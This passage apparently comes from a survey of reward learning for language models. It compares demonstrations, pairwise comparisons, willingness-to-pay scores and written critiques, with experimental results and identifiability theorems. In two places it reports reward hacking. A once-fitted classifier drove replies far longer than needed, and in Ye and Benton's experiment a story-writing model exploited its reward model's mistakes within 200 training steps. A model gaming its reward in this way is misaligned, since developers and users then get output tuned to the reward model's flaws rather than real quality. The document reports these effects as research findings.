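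For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to answer both audiences, with a separate classifier for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third company's model, judged the trained model's replies against the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers left out pairs where the order changed the verdict.

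They also tested two alternatives. One was DPO with GPT-5.1's reply as the winner and a saved reply from the small model as the loser, which is close to a single round of SPIN. The other used the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, without a classifier.

| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
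| DPO without SFT | 46.9% | |
| AI scores without SFT | 72.4% | |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | |
| SFT, then AI scores | 73.8% | |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED improved on SFT by reusing the same demonstrations, so SFT had left some of the information in them unused. PARED's lead over DPO is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap (83.0% to 88.2% for PARED, and 78.9% to 84.7% for DPO). With 500 demonstrations, PARED beat SFT even without an SFT stage, and adding that stage made little difference.

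The rows for AI scores help show where the reward came from. Without SFT, AI scores did as well as PARED, so the classifier seems to have added nothing to the scores. After SFT, AI scores made the model worse while PARED made it better, so the classifier evidently learned something useful from the demonstrations about how to combine the features. But when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3-4B, SFT followed by AI scores won 75.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for SFT followed by PARED. For that model, another AI's opinion of the replies was a better reward than the one PARED learned from the demonstrations.

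PARED also shows why a demonstration-based reward needs to be refitted using the model's latest replies as negatives. In one run, the researchers fitted the classifier only once. It tended to score longer replies higher, and the average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. The classifier then scored the model's replies above real demonstrations more than 90% of the time, although the win rate was only 58.1%. With regular refitting, replies stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. The previous section argued that people need to judge the learner's latest attempts. Here, comparing new replies with the old demonstrations did part of that job without new human judgments.

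### Where earlier judgements enter

None of these methods requires a person to compare two replies during training, but people or models may have compared replies earlier. The demonstrations in PARED came from GPT-5.1, an already trained assistant, and may carry over preferences that shaped its training. Two of PARED's eight features are direct judgements of quality by another AI. The reward PARED finds is therefore partly a new weighting of opinions it was given.

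The same is true of the other experiments to varying degrees. The dialogues used as SPIN's demonstrations came from OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human data. In one of their additional tests, Zhang and colleagues used 9,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4, which had been trained with RLHF.

Even LIMA relied on comparisons. Of its 1,000 examples, 400 were top answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, each with a net vote score of at least 10. Another 150 were chosen from the most upvoted posts in a Reddit writing forum. Those users had often read several answers to the same prompt and voted for the ones they liked. In a test on a smaller model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the helpfulness of the model's replies by half a point on a six-point scale. The researchers also had to look at the model's answers to decide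 when to stop training, because the answers improved even as the model got worse at predicting held-out text.

A good demonstration is useful evidence whether its author thought of it alone or chose it from ten drafts. But if its quality depends on earlier comparisons, learning from it doesn't show that comparisons were unnecessary.

The main comparison in PARED also had no arm with human preference labels, and its DPO arm used the same demonstrations as the other arms. The experiment is good evidence that SFT fails to use some of the information in demonstrations, but it doesn't measure how much human comparisons would have added.

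### The order among the model's own replies

A rule that always ranks the demonstration above other replies doesn't directly rank those other replies against each other. The learner has to estimate their order from how closely they resemble the demonstrations. But developers often need that order, because reinforcement learning strengthens some of a model's own replies over others.

Wiliński and colleagues' results suggest that the guess can be poor. They trained classifiers to distinguish GPT-5.1's demonstrations from replies by another model, GPT-OSS-20B. When given one of each, the classifiers scored the demonstration higher about 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. The researchers then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 replies to each new prompt, and compared the reply the classifier scored highest with another chosen at random. The judge preferred the highest-scoring reply only 58.2%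 of the time. The researchers suggest that the 16 replies were too similar for the choice to matter much, which may explain part of the drop.

The classifiers may also have learned to recognise the author. In a further test, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of replies, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without. The classifier's success rate fell from 87.5% across both audiences to about 68%, so much of what distinguished the demonstrations was apparently that GPT-5.1 had written them.

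Better replies did not always look more like the demonstrations. When PARED started from the SFT version of Qwen, its replies moved further from the demonstrations on a combined measure of the eight features, even though the judge preferred them. The improvement therefore can't have come simply from a closer match to GPT-5.1.

In the cancer example, a classifier may learn that A is better than both B and C. It could still easily score C above B, because C, like A, is warm and has no statistics, even though C makes a false promise. The teacher could correct this with a single comparison between B and C. She could also correct it through demonstrations, by writing B occasionally and C almost never, but that would be an odd request to make of someone hired to write good replies.

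## The case that comparisons say too little, and what scores and critiques add

If the teacher compares replies B and C and picks B, her choice shows that she prefers unrequested survival rates to a false promise. It doesn't show whether C is a little worse or does real harm, or whether she rejected C because it is false, short or too cheerful. Researchers who think comparisons leave out too much would add scores to show the size of a preference and critiques to show the reason for it.

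### One large win against two small ones

The size of a preference matters most when a developer has to choose between whole models. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three prompts. On one prompt, a careful model avoids a dangerous medical error that a polished model makes, which is worth 100 points. On the other two, the polished model has better spelling and style, worth 0.2 points each time. The polished model wins two of the three comparisons, so a developer who counts wins will choose it, even though adding up the points puts the careful model ahead by 99.6.

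Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal labels can always find the best available model. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would give the same labels no matter how many were collected, so any training method would choose the same model for both developers, and it would be the wrong model for one of them.

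Perfect demonstrations, like comparisons, wouldn't let a learner tell the two developers apart, because both would write the same best answer to each prompt.

The theorem matters only if improving some answers means giving up others. If a single model could give the best answer to every prompt, the direction of each preference would be enough to find it. To see whether real training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Trade-offs would explain this, but a held-out comparison can also get worse because the training data contained nothing like it.

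### Asking what an improvement is worth

One could ask people to score each answer out of five, but a step from 1 to 2 may not be worth the same as a step from 4 to 5, and different people use such scales differently. Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from economics instead. Labellers pick the better of two answers and then state their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get the better answer rather than the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, so a developer can add these amounts up and compare them across prompts. Training then makes the gap in reward match the stated amount w, by minimising

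(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough of these labels, the method always finds the best available model. They assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person and that the stated amounts are accurate.

Five hired labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 of these judgments. They reported that stating an amount took only 6–10% longer than picking the better answer. Some of the amounts are easy to understand. For a question about common data structures, the value of a proper list over a reply consisting only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" was 6.34. For a question about the term "nuclear family", where both answers were accurate but one was more formal and informative, the value was 0.13.

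Nobody paid anything, though Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that finds stated and real payments don't differ greatly. They gave a small set of pairs to more than one labeller, and the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

The researchers then trained one model on the amounts and another with DPO on the directions alone, and tested how well each predicted the amounts for new pairs. The model trained on amounts had 55.92% lower squared error. This is good evidence that the amounts are more than noise, but weaker evidence that ordinal labels lack the information, because only one model was trained to predict amounts.

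A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. Training with amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Whitfill and Slocum also expanded this version of the test after a promising pilot, so the result may be overstated.

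In their last experiment, they trained Mistral-7B on the human labels in the usual way. Most rows in the table show how often the trained model gave the better of two held-out answers the higher rank.

| Measure | DPO | Training with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
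| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts shifted training from style towards substance, as Whitfill and Slocum intended. But the gains were only a few percentage points, and across all pairs both models did little better than chance. When the researchers replaced the labellers with a reward model that supplied exact gaps, training with amounts achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. The theorem is therefore more convincing than the experiment with real people, whose amounts are much noisier.

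### What unlimited comparisons can miss

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) measure how much a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. They assume that a language model acquires a fixed set of strategies in pretraining, such as answering directly or stopping to check each step, and that later training only teaches it which strategy to use for which prompts. They also assume that the model can't tell all prompts apart. This setup resembles an election in which the strategies are the candidates and the prompts are the voters.

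They illustrate the problem with three prompts that look the same to the model, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. One set of values that fits their example is:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Points from rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The last column applies a voting rule called the Borda count. For each prompt, the best strategy gets two points, the next gets one and the worst gets none. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard RLHF implicitly follows this rule when the labels depend on something missing from the training data. Here the missing information is which of the three prompts the model is answering. RLHF therefore chooses X, although Z has the highest total value. Z is not the best strategy for any prompt, but it is never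 bad, and Zhao and colleagues call it a "compromise candidate".

Another training method could choose Z, but the comparisons would not justify that choice. If Z were worth only 0.1 on every prompt, its total would fall to 0.3 and X would be the right choice, yet every comparison would come out the same.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pretrained model and any training method that relies only on comparisons. For each combination of model and method, there are some values for which the trained model falls short of the best attainable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited computing power and unlimited, error-free comparisons, including comparisons that people make during training.

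A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies, and the prompts fall into ten equal groups that the model can't tell apart. Each group has a different favourite strategy. In nine of the groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, and the favourite is barely better than the rest. In the tenth, the favourite is worth 1 and the others almost nothing. Comparisons reveal the ten favourites but not which of them is worth 1.

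If the valuable favourite were known, a model would use it for every prompt, with an average value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. Otherwise, the safest choice is to use all ten favourites equally often, which gives an average of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, lower by a factor of about 6. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

The theorem describes worst cases. It shows that each method fails for some set of values, but not that people's actual values are like that, and nobody knows how to count the strategies in a real model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a similar ratio to measure what is lost when one model has to serve users who want different things. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the voters are prompts, so the loss can occur even when all users want the same things.

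Preventing the loss also takes surprisingly few scores. In the simplified case, a person could find the valuable favourite by scoring one answer from each of the ten groups. More generally, Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the shortfall within a constant factor by asking for a small number of scores, which grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that labellers could flag especially poor answers or say how strong a particular preference is. Whitfill and Slocum collected an amount for every pair, but on this analysis a developer could keep most comparisons as they are and add a few scores.

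Zhao and colleagues think that backtracking, where a model stops to question its own working, may be a real compromise candidate, since it wastes time on easy problems but helps on hard ones. They found two correct answers to each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of pairs. A model trained on such labels would learn to backtrack less.

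This test was somewhat biased against backtracking, because both answers in every pair were correct. If the comparisons had also included problems where the direct answer was wrong and backtracking fixed it, the labels would have favoured backtracking some of the time. A program can check many answers in maths, so developers don't need comparisons there. The worry is more serious for tasks such as research or trip planning, where people have to judge the result and may not notice which habits make it reliable.

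### Whether the frequency of choices can supply the size

One reply is that comparisons do reveal how strong a preference is, since Bradley–Terry can turn the frequency of a choice into a reward gap. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that standard RLHF picks up some of this information even though no one asks for it, partly because a reward model's built-in tendencies help it estimate that strength.

Pooling similar pairs may make up for having only one label for each, but Whitfill and Slocum also object that the frequency of a preference doesn't show how much the difference between two answers matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to an otherwise identical answer with one. Nearly everyone will also prefer accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Both frequencies are close to 100% because people can easily tell which answer is better,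 so Bradley–Terry assigns both pairs about the same gap in score.

Frequencies would be a poor measure of large gaps even if people followed the formula exactly. With β = 1, people choose the better answer 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2. They make about one mistake in 22,000 comparisons when the gap is 10, and about one in 10^43 when it is 100. No dataset could distinguish the last two gaps, although one improvement would be ten times as valuable as the other.

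Whitfill and Slocum also argue, less persuasively, that their data contradict Bradley–Terry because the stated amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would. The logistic curve in Bradley–Terry describes how often a judge picks each item in a given pair, and it doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from one pair to another. But there are other reasons to doubt the fit, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* starts from the concern that real comparisons may not follow any model with a single hidden score for each answer.

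The exact form of people's mistakes turns out to be crucial. Zhao and colleagues accept that a learner can recover the best policy if mistakes follow the usual exponential formula. They then consider another version of Bradley–Terry, in which the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its value u:

P(prefer 1 to 2) = u(1) / (u(1) + u(2))

Here, values of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to a 90% preference, and so do values of 0.009 and 0.001. The frequencies show the ratio between the values of two answers to the same prompt, but not whether the prompt is important. In this case, the worst shortfall grows with the number of strategies rather than its square root. The larger factor arises because this theorem allows some prompts to be worth more than others overall, which the theorem for error-free comparisons did not need, and not because mistakes make learning harder. A developer who relies on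 frequencies therefore has to know the right formula in advance, and can do little to check it with ordinary preference data.

Graded labels are a compromise between plain comparisons and full scores. They record how strongly a person prefers one answer to another, on a scale with a few levels. In the 2026 paper *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a reward model designed for such labels predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. Graded labels are easy to collect, but the top level still has to cover flaws of very different severity, from a missing paragraph to a fatal dose.

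*GOPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Because comparisons mostly provide an order, it trains the policy on the ranks of the rewards and ignores their sizes. This avoids relying on sizes that may mean little, but the method then can't help choose between the careful model and the polished one, because that choice depends on sizes.

### Turning a remark into a training signal

A score of 2 out of 100 for reply C would show that it is bad, but the teacher would still not have said why. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of truthfulness, warmth and length. B is truthful, cold and long, while C is false, warm and short. If the teacher picks B, the learner can conclude only that

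w(truth) + w(length) > w(warmth)

where each w is the weight on a feature. It could satisfy this by rewarding long replies and ignoring the truth. The remark "C makes a promise nobody can keep" points to the first weight. Feature-level rewards take advantage of this by giving separate scores for separate qualities, so that a remark about one of them doesn't change the others.

The simplest way to use a critique with language models is to have a model rewrite its reply according to the critique, then train on the new version as the target. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this method to early work by Scheurer and colleagues, who left the critique itself out of the training examples. In the cancer example, the remark that B gives unrequested numbers would lead to a version without them. This revision can serve as a demonstration, and it also forms a comparison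 with the original in which the winner is already known.

Later methods preserve more of what the person said by keeping the critique in the training data, so the model learns how particular words relate to particular changes. According to the survey, one risk is that the model will learn to follow any critique, including a mistaken one.

*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for robots to learn from remarks such as "slower, please". To first teach the robot what such words mean, the researchers collected pairs of movements, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, such as "move faster". Two networks learned to represent movements and sentences as lists of numbers, so that adding the list for "move faster" to the list for a movement gives roughly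 the list for a faster one. These sentences don't express a preference, so the researchers could use "move faster" even if every user would have wanted the robot to slow down.

After that, a person watches a single movement and makes a remark. If the person says "slower, please", the system works out the numbers for an imaginary slower movement and learns from two kinds of comparison:

- The slower movement is better than the one the person saw.
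- The slower movement is better than the ones that other remarks would have produced.

The second inference relies on the person having chosen to mention speed when they could have asked for anything. Jeon and colleagues used the same reasoning about unspoken alternatives to interpret instructions. Both kinds of comparison go into the Bradley–Terry formula like ordinary preference labels. The remark is useful because it implies several comparisons that nobody has to make, including some with movements the robot has never performed.

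Hirota and colleagues tested this with ten people and a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks in one session and 20 comparisons in another, and half the people did the comparisons first. In a survey, they rated language 23.9% higher on average. They also took 11.3% less time per answer with language, even though they had to type, because they watched one movement instead of two and didn't have to choose between nearly identical movements. Nine of the ten found language time-efficient, and only one said the same of comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for language.

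The sample was small, and all ten people had already tried language feedback with the robot in an earlier study. The method also needed a lot of preparation. For this one kitchen task, the researchers recorded 321 movements and used 496 sentences, built around three features they had chosen in advance: speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. In simulations, the networks matched a new sentence to the right direction of change only 83–85% of the time. Hirota and colleagues add that people often speak less clearly than this. "Be careful around that stove" could mean that the robot should go slower, stay higher or keep farther away. Someone who picks the better of two movements doesn't need to describe the difference, so the robot has no description to interpret.

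### Learning to judge from written feedback

Language models already understand most critiques, so developers don't need to teach them what the words mean. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a critique of two replies before it picks one. Developers usually train it by rewarding it for picking the same reply as the human labeller. But there are only two possible picks, so it can be right half the time by luck, and it gets the same reward for a correct pick whether its reasons are good or bad.

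In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also reward such a model for writing critiques that resemble the human ones. On several benchmarks, the resulting models consistently beat those trained only on preference labels. But human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues train another model to predict this reward for data without human critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly uses a small set of critiques to guide training on a much larger set of plain preference labels. In both cases, the critiques supplement the comparisons by helping the model interpret them.

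Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much written comments contribute. In their main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write short stories. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, acted as the expert, writing detailed comments on each story and then scoring it out of 100. Training directly on the expert's scores for around 100,000 stories raised the average score by 39 points. Ye and Benton then tried to get the same improvement with fewer expert judgments by training Qwen3-8B to replace the expert as a reward model.

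Without expert feedback, this reward model produced only 8% of the improvement before the stories started to get worse. When it learned to reproduce the expert's comments and scores, it produced the full improvement with a third as many expert judgments, and about 80% of it with a twentieth as many. Fresh feedback on the latest stories kept the reward model up to date. In a second experiment, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan alignment research experiments, the same method produced the full improvement with a tenth as many judgments.

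A reward model that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both comments and scores. One that learned only from the scores did much worse, even with more data. In every round, the story writer began to exploit that model's mistakes within 200 training steps, and the expert's opinion of the stories fell. This seems to count against the idea that size is the main thing missing from comparisons. However, comments often make clear how serious a fault is, so a reward model can learn about size from them too.

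The test wasn't quite fair to scores, however. The reward model trained on scores produced a number directly, while the others could write out their reasoning first, which may have made them harder to exploit. Ye and Benton also had no reward model trained on comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how comments would have done against comparisons. They ran each method only once or twice. The comments came from a language model, which can write careful comments on thousands of stories, as few human experts would.

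### Stated reasons and real ones

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choices by differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found something similar when people compared AI replies. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs and then explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected and described it as the one they had picked. The workers noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One worker had chosen a reply explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer comes from the planet Venus. The next page showed a reply that called Lucifer itself a planet, and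 the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

When people missed a swap, a developer couldn't have detected it from the length of their explanation or the time they took to write it, because both matched those of genuine explanations. Some of these explanations did fit the reply the person had originally chosen, which suggests that people sometimes remembered their real reasons without noticing the switch. Swaps were probably also easy to miss because the replies were unfamiliar, the workers may not have cared about the subjects, and they never saw the two replies side by side again. An oncology nurse would be more likely to notice if someone showed her a false promise and told her she had chosen it.

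Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so preference labels are unreliable too. But the swap happened after the person had chosen, so it did not affect the original label. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that explanations are unreliable than that comparisons are.

An explanation that isn't the real cause of a choice can still be useful if it helps predict the next one. If the teacher always prefers kind replies and always describes them as "clear", a reward model can learn what she means by "clear". Inaccurate explanations are more dangerous when a method takes them literally. Hirota and colleagues' system relies on the assumption that people mention the improvement they want most, but they may only mention the first one that comes to mind. Suppose the teacher prefers A to B because it is kind but writes that it is more concise. A model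 trained to treat that remark as her real reason will reward short replies, including C. Given only her preference, the model could still have learned from later comparisons that she cares about kindness.

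## What each kind of feedback could settle with unlimited data

From unlimited demonstrations, a developer would learn exactly how often the teacher writes each reply, and from unlimited comparisons, exactly how often she prefers one reply to another. Anything about her values that was still unclear could not be identified from that kind of feedback alone. The two kinds can therefore be compared by proof, without an experiment.

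### Grouping rewards that produce the same data

Skalse and colleagues treat each kind of feedback as a function f that maps a reward function to all the data someone with that reward would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this feedback can distinguish R₁ from R₂, so the two belong in the same group. With unlimited data, a learner can narrow the true reward down to one group, but no further.

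Finer groups therefore mean more information. Feedback f is at least as informative as feedback g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

This holds whenever one could work out g's data from f's. For example, a softmax demonstrator takes the best action most often, so an observer can see from her behaviour what a perfect demonstrator would do. Her demonstrations therefore settle everything a perfect demonstrator's would, and perhaps more.

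The theorems cover people who act over many steps in a world where chance plays a part. A reward belongs to a single *step*, which consists of a person's situation, what they do, and the situation that results. The softmax demonstrator chooses only her action, with probabilities that depend on what each action is worth on average, counting everything that follows.

### Shaping and redistribution

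Two ways of changing a reward function explain most of the results. *Potential shaping* gives each situation a credit. The reward for a step then rises by the credit of the situation it leads to and falls by the credit of the situation it leaves:

R₂ = R₁ + γ · (credit of the new situation) − (credit of the old situation)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a reward function adds 9 points when a user calms down and subtracts 10 at the next step. Discounted by one step, the 10 points count as 9, so the two changes cancel and give no reason to act differently. Over a whole trajectory, only the credit assigned to the starting situation is left, and no action can affect that.

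When an action's result is uncertain, *successor-state redistribution* changes the values of the possible results but keeps their average value the same. For example, if an action has two equally likely results, a redistribution could add 4 points to one and subtract 4 from the other.

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' main results. A clip is part of a trajectory, and an unreachable step is one that cannot happen from any starting situation.

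| Unlimited data | What they leave open | Always enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a softmax demonstrator | Shaping, redistribution, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Exact scores for full trajectories | Shaping that gives starting situations no credit, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
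| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping that gives all starting situations equal credit, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least everything that noisy comparisons leave open, and the overall scale | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | At least the overall scale and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments nearly everything except the order of the rewards | No |

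When judges make mistakes in exactly the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model describes, their noisy comparisons of full trajectories determine almost as much as exact scores do. The comparisons determine the differences between trajectories' total rewards, but not the totals themselves, which exact scores would provide.

The result for clips is stronger than it would be in practice, because it allows a judge to compare a single step with an empty clip in which nothing happens. That comparison gives the step's reward directly, but it would be an odd thing to ask a rater. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes none of the answers, but it can still change behaviour by making a long episode more attractive than a short one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that added 50 synthetic comparisons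 to each dataset to make up for this kind of gap. The learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

### A question that half of users welcome

Suppose the assistant can ask the user with cancer whether they want to hear survival figures. Half of users are relieved to be asked, and the other half are distressed. Not asking is the safe option, worth 0. A candid teacher thinks asking is worth 1 however the user reacts. A gentle teacher thinks it is worth 5 if the user is relieved and −3 if the user is distressed.

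| Teacher | Relief | Distress | Average if each is equally likely | Average if distress is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gentle | 5 | −3 | 1 | −2.2 |

The gentle teacher's reward is a redistribution of the candid teacher's. As softmax demonstrators with β = 1, both teachers would ask 73% of the time. Their demonstrations would contain the same mix of relieved and distressed users, since chance determines how users react. You could not tell from any number of demonstrations in this setting which teacher had produced them.

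Comparisons quickly tell the two teachers apart. If each teacher compared two transcripts in which the assistant asked the question, one ending in relief and the other in distress, the candid teacher would pick each transcript half the time. The gentle teacher would pick the one ending in relief 99.97% of the time.

The teacher can compare results that she couldn't choose between when she was acting. Unlike the advantages in the case for comparisons, this one doesn't depend on her being a better judge than writer, or on the assistant making mistakes she would never make. But she does have to judge the results. If she judges only the decision, both transcripts contain the same one. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the fitted reward then effectively measures how far each action falls short of the best one, which has the same ambiguity as softmax demonstrations.

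A small change to the numbers shows why noise adds information. Suppose relief is worth 3, not asking is worth 0, and distress is worth either −1 or −5. An infallible judge would rank relief first, not asking second and distress last in both cases. But if relief and distress are equally likely, asking is worth 1 on average in the milder case and −1 in the worse one, so asking is the right choice only in the milder case. A noisy judge would prefer a distressed user to not asking 27% of the time in the milder case and 0.7% of the time in the worse one, so the frequency of that choice distinguishes the two. Noise helps only if it depends on the reward, so a demonstrator who acts at random a fixed 10% of the time reveals no more than a perfect one.

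An infallible judge can still reveal sizes by comparing longer stretches of behaviour. She could compare a day when the assistant asked two users, leaving one relieved and the other distressed, with a day when it asked nobody. If we ignore the discount, the day with the questions is worth 2 in the milder case and −2 in the worse one, so her choice shows which case is true.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general result behind this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a trajectory's total is a discounted sum of the rewards for its steps, stretching and shifting are the only changes to the totals that preserve their order. Error-free comparisons can therefore settle nearly as much as noisy ones, but only if they cover every conceivable trajectory, including ones that could never happen, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. The previous section's impossibility results for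 ordinal labels are about comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so asking people to compare whole batches of answers may get around them.

### When the odds change

As long as the assistant meets the same mix of users, it doesn't need to know which teacher it learned from, because asking is the right choice for both. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that a reward that fits unlimited softmax demonstrations ranks all policies correctly if the environment stays the same and the demonstrator really is softmax.

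Now suppose a hospital offers the assistant to people in the waiting room right after their diagnosis, and 90% of them would find the question distressing. Asking is still worth 1 to the candid teacher but −2.2 to the gentle one. Whether the assistant should ask now depends on which teacher's values it has, and the earlier demonstrations can't show that.

Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how wrong the learned reward can be after such a change. For every action whose odds are different in the new environment, one can choose any value at all. Some reward function will fit the old demonstrations perfectly and give the actions exactly those values. The proof amounts to solving two equations. If relief is worth x and distress is worth y, the old demonstrations show that

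0.5x + 0.5y = 1

In the waiting room, asking is worth 0.1x + 0.9y. This can equal any number while x and y still satisfy the first equation.

Even a tiny change in the odds can turn asking from a gain into a loss on average. If relief is worth 101 and distress −99, asking is worth 1 on average when half of users feel distressed and −1 when 51% do. Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land in the square directly to the right, the one above that, or the one below that. One reward might give 1 point for each landing, while another might give −1 for the straight landing and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1 point on the slippery floor, so a demonstrator would behave the same way under either. On a dry floor, where the robot always goes straight, going right earns a point under the first reward and loses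 a point under the second.

These are worst cases, and a small change in the odds does serious harm only when the stakes are high. If every reaction is worth between −10 and 10, a shift of one percentage point changes the value of asking by at most 0.2. The shift from 50% to 90% is much more dangerous, but also easier for a developer to notice.

Demonstrations could also solve the problem if they came from both settings. In the waiting room, the candid teacher would still ask 73% of the time and the gentle one 10%. Combining demonstrations from the two settings would give two equations for x and y, which is enough to find both. Skalse and colleagues also recommend collecting data from several environments, because most kinds of feedback have similar ambiguities within a single one. But before the assistant is needed in the waiting room, someone would have to demonstrate good behaviour there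 or in another setting where the odds differ in a similar way.

The example can be adapted to rewards that depend only on the situation and the action, which is how many researchers define them. This definition rules out redistribution on its own, and Skalse and colleagues wrote that softmax demonstrations would then settle as much as noisy comparisons of trajectories do. Skalse and Abate later pointed out that redistribution can still combine with shaping. For example, one could treat the user's relief or distress as a new situation and give the reward there. Such a reward fits the narrower definition, but the candid and gentle teachers would still give the same demonstrations.

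Comparisons of full trajectories also have a weakness, because shaping cancels out only for one discount factor. The 9 points for calming the user and the 10 points taken back at the next step cancel when γ is 0.9. If the assistant plans with a γ of 0.5, they add up to 9 − 5 = 4, which gives it a reason to calm the user even if the teacher sees no value in that. Softmax demonstrations and comparisons of full trajectories could not show whether these extra points were part of the teacher's reward, but comparisons of clips could if one of the clips ended before the 10 points were taken away.

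### One prompt and one reply

Language models usually learn in a simpler setting. The model reads a prompt and writes a reply, and a rater sees the text but not what the user did next. The whole reply counts as one action with nothing after it. The softmax formula then makes p(y | x), the probability of writing reply y to prompt x, proportional to exp(β · r(x, y)). Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = ln p(y | x) / β + a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt

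Unlimited demonstrations therefore determine the reward of every reply up to one unknown constant per prompt. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a general version of this result and notes that the logarithm of the demonstrator's probabilities is one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

Under Bradley–Terry, how often people prefer one reply to another gives only the gap between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the gap, so comparisons also leave one unknown constant per prompt. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves that reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same softmax policy. *ResponseRank* adds that the replies have to be linked through chains of comparisons. If no comparison connects two sets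 of replies, the reward gap between them stays unknown.

Each kind of data can therefore stand in for the other. The softmax teacher in the opening section writes reply A 66.5% of the time and reply B 24.5% of the time, so given a choice between them, she would pick A 66.5 / (66.5 + 24.5) = 73% of the time. Conversely, she prefers A to B by odds of 2.72 to 1 and A to C by odds of 7.39 to 1, and those odds are enough to work out how often she would write each reply.

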